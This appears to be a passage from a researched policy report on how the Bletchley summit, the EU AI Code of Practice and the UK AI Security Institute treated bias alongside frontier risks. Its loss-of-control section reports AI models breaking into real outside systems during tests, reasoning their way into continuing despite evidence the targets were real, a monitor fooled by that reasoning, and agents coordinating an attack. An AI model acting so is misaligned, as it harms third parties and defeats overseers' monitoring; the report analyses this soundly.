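The summit's organisers had left societal harms to others, but one of the eight roundtables on 1 November discussed them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises all eight. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session on integrating frontier AI into society, which covered crime, elections and global inequality. Its summary contained the summit's strongest language about the present, describing the societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights,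 fairness, and equality". The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, was more cautious. It concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, but that the evidence was insufficient to rule one out for future models.

Another roundtable, on national policy, concluded that governments should address misuse, loss of control and wider societal harms together. But the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave some priority to the first two, reporting that participants had recognised them, along with sudden leaps in capability, as "particularly pressing". Participants had disagreed about which risks should come first. They had noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms, which they said deserved "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency".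 The chair announced that the UK's new AI Safety Institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control, but the government later narrowed this remit.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to, has a similar structure. An early paragraph on AI in general lists fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights among the issues that countries urgently need to address. The next paragraph covers the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI, namely misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It adds that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. The more specific commitments later in the text, on testing and shared research, concern frontier safety, and the countries made no comparable plan for dealing with bias.

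| Harm | Scope of the summit, September 2023 | Discussion paper, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Left to other processes | Societal harms | Paragraph on AI in general |
| Accidental false information | Left to other processes | Societal harms | Not named separately |
| Disinformation | Not distinguished from misinformation | Misuse | Frontier paragraph, as a risk that AI may amplify |
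| Job losses | Left to other processes | Societal harms | Not named |
| Cyber and biological attacks | On the agenda | Misuse | Frontier paragraph |
| Loss of control | On the agenda | Its own heading | Frontier paragraph |

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

The cross-cutting factors are the discussion paper's main reason for considering such different harms together. Developers who cannot test a model thoroughly may miss both that it is biased against some job applicants and that it will help with a weapon. If they don't pay for the damage, they will probably spend too little on preventing either. But harms with the same cause may still need different remedies. Stronger safeguards against dangerous requests would not help an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects in normal use, whereas making developers pay for harm could reduce both problems.

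Officials also wrote that the risks "can interact with and amplify each other". For example, an AI system could gain influence more easily if people had already handed many decisions to such systems. Cyberattacks can reduce trust in digital services and discourage people from taking part in democratic life. A regulator responsible for only one of these interacting harms could miss part of the damage.

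Another reason was public trust. The UK government described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. By this reasoning, a scandal over biased lending belongs on the same list as a chemical attack, because either could turn the public against the technology. But trust is a poor basis for setting priorities, because people may never learn that a hiring tool treated them unfairly, and a harm that nobody notices doesn't reduce trust.

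The UK government's companion paper argues that measures against today's harms are likely to be good preparation for some future risks, since those will include more severe versions of the same harms, and that governments can learn which measures work. It also warns that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

The broad language may instead have a political explanation, though this is an inference. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Michael Frank counted nine countries at the summit that belonged to neither the G7, the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI, among them China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. Delegates asked for wider access to AI and a fairer share of its benefits, and a declaration about superintelligence alone would have offered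 such countries little. Frank also thought policymakers were underestimating the scepticism of civil society, and a paragraph on fairness and bias might have appealed to those sceptics. The host had a motive to be inclusive, but the delegates may have included these harms simply because they considered them serious. We can't tell from the declaration's wording which explanation is right.

### The dispute over the narrow agenda

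Critics questioned whether the other bodies could do their share of the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, as saying that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". If the government leaves bias to the white paper, neither the summit nor legislation may address it. Jack Stilgoe suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as other possible priorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the summit risked overlooking many important harms and solutions.

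US Vice President Kamala Harris questioned the ranking of harms. In a speech at the US embassy on the summit's first day, she described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her argument is that severity depends on whose life one considers, because a harm that humanity would survive can still ruin a person's life, and this has already happened to many people. But this doesn't mean the man's case needs a meeting of 28 countries, since a national regulator could order the insurer to restore his cover.

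The guest list also drew criticism. Frank reports that most civil society organisations in London for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead. Some suspected that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety for their own interests. Companies do have a reason to prefer talking about future models, since rules for those would not affect the products they already sell, but that doesn't make the risks of future models any less real.

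The agenda's defenders could point out that bias and misinformation already had international forums, while misuse of the most advanced models had none that included China. CSIS treats the summit's precise scope as a response to this gap and judges the event a substantive contribution. Many countries in 2023 also had discrimination laws under which a rejected applicant could sue an employer, but no comparable body of law required a developer to test whether its next model would help someone make a weapon. One country's precautions would also be of little use if a developer elsewhere released the same capability to everyone.

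This defence is stronger for misuse than for the harms left to other forums. The nine countries Frank counted were outside three of the four forums to which the government had referred those harms. They did have a forum in UNESCO, whose 193 members had all adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but that recommendation is not binding.

UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* defends the agenda by pointing to who is giving the warnings. It argues that people should take OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton at their word when they describe dangers, and says AI executives have been much more open about risks than tobacco executives were about smoking. A company's admission that its product could be dangerous is some evidence of danger, because the admission can damage sales. It is less useful for deciding between risks, since an executive may speak openly about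 a future catastrophe and say little about a biased product already on the market.

Participants at the summit's preparatory events had asked for a clearer picture of the evidence, and the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report, which went beyond the summit's two priorities.

### Political advertising in 2026

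In 2023 officials called the risk that AI would degrade public information "significant". They expected cheap, realistic content that falsely portrayed people and events, and feared that it would reduce trust in elections. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide a test. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 elections. That implies campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024, which is part of why the multiple is so large.

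Much of the detail comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that by mid-October the group had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. The $137 million averages roughly $620,000 an ad. That money went on showing the ads to voters, so it is a poor guide to what they cost to make, but it does show that campaigns thought AI-made material was worth broadcasting widely.

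Republican groups made most of the ads. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that AI had let these groups show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice of AI material. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing notices to a patchwork of state laws.

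Officials were therefore right about the spread of such material, but these spending figures cannot confirm their fear about trust, because they don't measure how many viewers believed an ad or changed their vote. The ads also fit awkwardly under the paper's headings, because a campaign that deliberately fabricates an opponent's words is producing disinformation, while the gradual loss of trust in all video is a societal harm.

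At the 2023 summit, several attendees warned of election interference in the near future, and the chair pointed to G7 projects on disinformation and election integrity. Three years later, whether a voter in the United States learned that an ad was AI-made still depended largely on the voter's state and the campaign running the ad.

### Software flaws and cyberattacks in 2026

Officials judged in 2023 that AI gave attackers only limited help because models often invented things or gave unhelpful answers. They expected this help to grow and thought AI agents might eventually carry out cyberattacks on their own.

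The first judgement is out of date, since the competition that Bengio and colleagues reported showed how well an AI agent can find flaws in real software. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out predominantly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations and biological misuse. One company team therefore deals with influence operations and biological misuse together, much as the 2023 paper grouped them.

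Such reports cover only what a company notices on its own service. They can't show what attackers do privately with open-weight models, a gap that officials identified in 2023.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI is still uncertain. Officials expected defence to lag at first because they thought finding and repairing flaws with AI might require much more capable models. Models have since become good at finding flaws, but somebody still has to write each fix and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without the fix.

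### Loss of control in 2026

The discussion paper's best-known phrase about loss of control, "hypothetical and hotly disputed", referred to the catastrophic form, in which AI systems gain control over something as important as weapons or financial systems. Officials believed the models of 2023 lacked the capabilities for this but showed early signs of them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. After finding the incidents,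 Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets that they mistook for part of the exercise. The September assessment attributes them partly to misalignment. Anthropic found "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, not that it discriminated. It also found recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm.

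The evidence for this was strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model did stop its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. But when researchers reran that case, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

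Researchers also simulated the situation, using an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the tester was looking for failures and the surroundings were fake, as the models' reasoning correctly described whenever it called them that.

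These incidents show that models can break into real systems without being asked to attack them, and that pre-release tests can fail to predict it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's reasoning, including the claim that everything was simulated. This evidence supports the 2023 paper's concern about testing more directly than its concern about AI systems that seek power.

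Officials said an AI system would need both the capability and the disposition to reduce human control. The incidents provide some evidence of the capability, at least in hacking, but much less of the disposition. The models kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no concealment, coordination between agents or goals beyond the task. Nobody lost the ability to shut them down. A reckless model could still do great damage without being disposed to gain influence, but that would be a different failure from the one officials described.

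The assessment is limited because Anthropic was judging its own models and relied heavily on their written reasoning, which does not always reflect what determines their actions. Anthropic has therefore agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

The configuration error doesn't explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions. The four Claude incidents involved no coordination, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack lasting several days on the AI company Hugging Face.

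## The EU Code of Practice: how discrimination left the mandatory list

In 2023, the UK government left bias to other forums when it set the agenda for a summit. The European Union had to make a similar choice when applying its AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. The first two drafts of the Code would have committed every developer that signed it to assess large-scale discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, dropped this commitment, and the final Code of July 2025 did not restore it.

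### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model to the companies that build products on it and use them. The impact can come from the models' reach. It can also come from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Written as a formula, the definition is

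systemic risk = specific to high-impact capabilities AND (impact through reach OR impact through harm) AND able to spread at scale.

Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so discrimination by a widely used model can easily meet the middle condition. The dispute is about the word "specific", which the Act does not define. On a narrow reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if it comes from something the most advanced models can do and others can't. On a wider reading, the risk only has to be characteristic of such models, for example because so many companies build on them.

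Recital 110 gives some support to the wider reading. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have drawn attention to, along with weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control, disinformation and harm to privacy. It also states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. But a risk does not automatically satisfy Article 3(65) because international bodies consider it important, and the recital does not state that every risk it lists does so.

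### Discrimination in the four texts

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio; Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper that defined frontier models; and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on AI in society. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

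The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The persuasion and manipulation category included "large-scale disinformation or misinformation".

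A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept five risks on the list. One was "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which the drafters said could arise, for example, if many organisations used a model to make important decisions about people, or if developers built other products on a model and passed on its discriminatory patterns. The list no longer named misinformation. Its entry on manipulation now covered election interference and coordinated campaigns, and the draft mentioned a model's tendency to invent facts only as a possible source of risk.

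The drafters also published the considerations they had used to choose the five. They had asked whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether its impact was significant, whether major international frameworks recognised it, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how. In December 2024, then, they thought discrimination did well enough on these considerations to be mandatory.

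In March, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the mandatory list to four risks, without discrimination. It moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", with privacy, the environment and false content. A signatory had to select one of these only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters said they had revised the list to focus on risks specific to those capabilities. They considered some of the excluded risks serious, but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The UK government had used almost the same phrase about bias and misinformation in 2023.

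Accounts of the Code differ on which draft made discrimination optional, but the texts leave no doubt that it was the third.

| Text | Mandatory risks | Discrimination | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Mandatory | Mandatory, as part of persuasion and manipulation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | Not named; invented facts are a source of risk |
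| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional, as "false content" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Four | Signatories consider it but may exclude it | Signatories consider it but may exclude it |

Article 3(65) did not change between December and March, but the same drafters reached opposite conclusions from it in that time. They may have corrected a mistake after reading the 336 responses to their second draft, but the Act's wording evidently allows both conclusions.

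In the final text, the drafters moved slightly back towards the critics' position. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, requires signatories to draw on examples that include non-discrimination when they look for possible risks. The drafters also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk, and expanded the entry on invented facts to mention misinformation.

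### The procedure in the final Code

A signatory works out which systemic risks its model poses in four steps:

1. It lists risks that the model could pose, under five types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It takes into account research, past incidents and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it.
2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. Three characteristics are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain.
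3. It decides on this basis which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. It adds four specified risks, whatever it decided in the previous step: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

In the second step, the signatory also considers six "contributing" characteristics. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, takes effect quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm.

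For every risk it identifies, the signatory must then write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory may not go ahead until it has made the risk acceptable, which can mean withholding the model from the market or recalling it.

The only special treatment the four specified risks get at this stage is that the signatory must define risk tiers for them. These are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The difference is modest, so a discrimination risk that passes the third step is treated almost the same as a biological one. The third step, in which the developer judges its own model, therefore matters most.

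The Code also still lists discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce misinformation as sources of systemic risk. It classes them as model propensities, which are things a model tends to do rather than things it is able to do. A signatory analysing manipulation, for example, should consider whether its model treats voters of different ethnic groups differently. But the listing doesn't oblige the signatory to reduce bias that contributes to no systemic risk.

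### Hiring bias and political persuasion

Suppose several companies build tools for screening job applicants on the same advanced model, and the model produces the 2-point callback gap between White and Black applicants from the earlier example. If the tools process 5 million applications from Black applicants a year, the gap leads to 100,000 extra rejections.

The developer must put this risk on its initial list because non-discrimination is among the Code's examples. The risk affects enough people to have a significant impact, and it spreads along the value chain because each tool inherits the model's bias. But it probably fails the remaining test, because older models and simple task-specific ones can discriminate in the same way, so using a weaker model would not remove the harm. On the narrow reading, the developer can therefore exclude the risk in the third step.

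The result could change if bias grew worse as models became more capable, because part of the risk would then depend on capability. A study of prejudice against African American English suggests this happens with one kind of bias. Part of the risk might also depend on capability if only the most advanced models could act as agents that run an entire recruitment process, from finding candidates to interviewing them.

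Suppose a political campaign uses the same model to deceive 10 million voters about its opponents in personal conversations. If this changes one vote in 200, the campaign gains 50,000 votes. This risk also belongs on the initial list, since the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes. Such deception could have a large effect on society, and anyone with access to the model could attempt it.

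It is harder to say whether this risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Campaigns deceived voters long before AI, and a small model can write a misleading leaflet. One can argue that the risk is specific because only a capable model can hold millions of tailored conversations at once, but in 2025 there was little evidence of anyone doing so outside experiments. A developer that applied the narrow reading strictly might exclude this risk too.

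At the fourth step, the developer loses that choice. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, which plainly covers the campaign. The developer must set tiers for harmful manipulation. One tier might be a model that changes the voting intentions of 5% of people in a ten-minute conversation (an invented figure). The developer must then test how close its model comes to these tiers, and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable.

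The drafters thus treated the two cases differently mainly because they had decided in advance that manipulation qualifies. The three essential characteristics alone might not have distinguished them.

The Code treats a chatbot that tells a voter to turn up a day late like the hiring tool. The error is not harmful manipulation, because nobody is strategically distorting the voter's beliefs. The developer would have to consider it as false content, but could exclude it because weaker models make the same mistake. Discrimination is still on the mandatory list in one form, since the definition of manipulation includes "exploitation based on protected characteristics" such as ethnicity.

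### Does the risk have to be specific to the frontier?

In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They wanted the Commission to state clearly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to those capabilities. They had written the chapter, with its demanding procedure, for a small group of developers. If a model's reach were enough to make a risk systemic, a developer might have to go through that procedure for every harm a popular product can cause, including bad medical advice and copied homework.

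Their choice of tiers suggests a further reason, although they did not give it in these terms. Signatories must define tiers by capability, but bias is a propensity. There is no obvious level of ability at which a model becomes too discriminatory to release, and a more capable model may be fairer than a weaker one. Loss of control also depends partly on propensities, but a model must be quite capable to escape control.

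The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, gave the best-developed reply. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises the drafters for adding a second condition. The duties already apply only to the most advanced models, and now each risk must also come from the capabilities that make those models advanced. CDT argues that a model on which thousands of products depend can greatly amplify an old harm, and that the Act reflects this by linking systemic risk to reach.

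The Act supports the drafters on one part of this dispute. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately from the class of models, so the second requirement is in the law itself. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and also have a significant impact, and reach is one of two ways it can have that impact. Recital 110 is consistent with this, because a risk can be specific to advanced models and still grow with their reach. The final Code accordingly treats growth with reach as a contributing characteristic, which cannot replace an essential one.

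CDT's reading of "specific" is more convincing. The recital that explains systemic risk mentions discrimination, which would be strange if the narrow reading were the only possible one. CDT also points out that developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and that the Act counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights among these. Lawmakers clearly expected developers of these models to pay some attention to rights, though reporting a breach afterwards is a weaker duty than assessing the risk beforehand.

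The narrow reading also has the same weakness as relative definitions of the frontier. Once many cheaper models can help a novice make a biological weapon, the risk has grown but is no longer specific to the most advanced models. If the test were applied consistently, it would eventually remove even biological weapons from the mandatory list. They stay on the list because the fourth step exempts them from the test, while discrimination still has to pass it.

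One of CDT's criticisms, that the third draft omitted environmental risk altogether, is mistaken. The draft's optional appendix included the environment.

Other critics had objected before discrimination left the list. Commenting on the first draft, CDT (2024) thought the drafters were neglecting "evidenced current risks" to fundamental rights in favour of theoretical ones. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, warned in its response, *EU AI Act*, that risks with more recent evidence might get too few resources. It also doubted that developers could handle such risks by examining a model without its context. That doubt partly supports the drafters, since it is a reason to regulate hiring tools directly. Researchers have also used the term "systemic risk" more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) has separate categories for discrimination and control.

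### Do other laws cover discrimination?

The drafters said the excluded risks could be dealt with under the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT replied that these laws mostly bind large platforms or the makers and users of AI systems, and rarely bind model developers.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the most relevant of the four to the hiring example, because the Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. Article 9 requires the company that makes such a tool to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. CDT argues that this excludes bias in the underlying model, which the toolmaker cannot retrain. That slightly overstates the limit, because a toolmaker can run paired résumés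 through its product, hide names from the model, or choose a different model. But it can't correct the bias in the model itself, and 20 toolmakers may have to find the same fault separately.

Article 10 requires checks for bias in a system's data. According to CDT, it affects the model's developer only if that company also supplies the hiring tool. The third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share this with the companies building on their models. The Act also requires public bodies and providers of certain private services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, but most private employers are exempt.

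The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to an employer that processes applicants' personal data, and it restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. It is less certain whether the GDPR applies to a model itself. CDT cites an opinion by the EU's data protection authorities that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside the law.

The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It helps against a manipulation campaign on a large social network but is of almost no use to a rejected job applicant. The Digital Markets Act regulates the market power of a few very large companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights, so CDT is right that it offers little here.

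EU equality law, which the drafters did not name, protects the applicant most directly. It forbids racial discrimination in employment whatever tool the employer uses, including indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group. But the applicant has to suspect discrimination before bringing a claim, which is difficult when software rejects people one at a time without explanation. Winning a case against one employer also doesn't change the model that other employers use.

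CDT's description of these laws is therefore largely accurate, but it doesn't settle where the duty belongs. Whether a model discriminates depends partly on its instructions, the job and how much the employer relies on its score, and the developer may never see any of these.

The existing-law argument is weak for a different reason. It applies equally to risks that stayed on the list. Criminal law forbids hacking, and the AI Act itself prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. The third draft even used the Commission's guidelines on that prohibition to explain what harmful manipulation means. Criminal law punishes the attacker and equality law binds the employer, but neither makes a developer test its model, so the drafters couldn't use that gap to justify treating hacking and discrimination differently. Existing law doesn't explain why manipulation is on the mandatory list and discrimination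 is not, so the drafters' case depends mostly on specificity.

Delays to the rules for high-risk systems have further weakened their case. In March 2025 these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Until December 2027, the part of the AI Act meant to address biased hiring tools does not apply to them. Member states are also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be the contact point for supervising AI products.

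Separate laws have dealt with some other harms faster. Since August 2026 deployers have had to label deepfakes, which bears on political deception. The same amendments that delayed the rules for hiring tools also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Code's drafters had asked in 2024 how it should treat such images, and in the end listed them only as examples to consider. A direct ban is simpler than a systemic risk assessment, but it suits content that is always unlawful. Bias in hiring is statistical, which makes a ban harder to write.

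### What signatories do about the other risks

Developers describe their procedures for systemic risk in safety frameworks. The frameworks that leading signatories published in 2025 concentrated on extreme risks. OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment, and the company added a section on harmful manipulation that September. Neither framework specified a level of discriminatory bias at which the company would withhold a model.

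A month after the final Code, METR (2025) published a template with a similar emphasis. METR based it mainly on the safety chapter and wrote it for a hypothetical developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". Since METR specialises in such risks, the template is weak evidence of what the Code requires, but it shows how easily a developer can read the chapter as covering only catastrophic risks.

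Signatories do test for bias outside these frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published results from a standard test of social stereotypes in their reports on new models. A bad score might well lead either company to retrain a model, but neither has committed in advance to a level of bias it considers unacceptable, as both must for the risk of cyberattacks.

Outsiders may find it hard to learn why a developer excluded a risk. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they must publish only summaries, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CDT noticed a related gap in the third draft, which required external assessors to examine the risks a developer had selected, but not to question the selection.

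In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The Code's preference for capability tiers suits companies like OpenAI, whose framework used such tiers before the Code was finished.

### Enforcement and amendment in late 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained powers to impose fines, demand documents, test models and order changes. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

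That article covers all systemic risks, including those the Code does not name. The drafters acknowledged in the third draft that developers must still assess systemic risks the Code omits. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory to justify excluding discrimination. A company that builds products on a model can also complain to the office about the model's developer, through a channel that opened in August. It might use this channel to report bias that it has found but cannot remove.

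The Commission's public statements have concerned other risks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These cases involve cyberattacks and possible loss of control, two of the four specified risks.

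The office is less likely to turn to the unspecified risks soon because it has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, although the two figures may not count the same posts. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

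The Code was still the usual route to compliance in December 2026, and enforcement so far has not changed its four specified risks. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review around July 2027, five months before the rules for hiring tools take effect. The reviewers could put discrimination back on the mandatory list without new legislation. The Commission could achieve much the same result with guidance that adopts the wider reading of "specific".

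CDT will have some influence over that discussion. On 16 November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of CDT's European branch, as one of its two chairs for the next two years. The Forum advises the Commission but cannot change the Code.

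## The UK AI Security Institute: bias removed from a testing body's remit

Before the EU's drafters made discrimination an optional risk to consider in their code for companies, British ministers had made a similar change to a public body that tests AI models. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and planned for it to test models for bias as well as for weapons knowledge and loss of control. Fifteen months later, a different government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The institute kept studying other social effects of AI, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

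### The founding remit

Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* reported at the time that the institute would test new models before and after release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the details in a policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It planned early tests in four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, which have good uses but could also help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or obtain a weapon
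- societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy, persuasion, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination
- system safety and security, such as how easily an attacker can break a model's safeguards or steal its weights
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention

DSIT expected to do some of the work on societal impacts after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. It also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

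The institute was not a regulator and would not declare any model safe or decide whether a company could release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. DSIT argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also wanted the institute to concentrate on research that nobody else could do or was doing. Both principles favoured work on weapons, but the second did not rule out work on bias, because in 2023 few organisations outside the AI companies were evaluating the most advanced models at all.

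The AI Safety Institute hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts when it had recruited only 23 technical researchers. It also invited grant applications on social topics, including the risk that AI would reinforce biases when used in transport or the emergency services, according to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

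### The change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department was addressing those issues through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

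Kyle's remit for the institute went beyond harm by human attackers. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The letter and the institute's later work show that it still covered AI running out of control, although Meyer, writing before the letter, had thought it no longer appeared to be focusing on this.

Kyle played down the change in a statement to Parliament, describing the new name as a better reflection of "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that its focus had been on security from the start. They were right about the emphasis, since three of the four original areas concerned misuse, safeguards and control. But the founding plan also included tests for bias, which the government had now removed.

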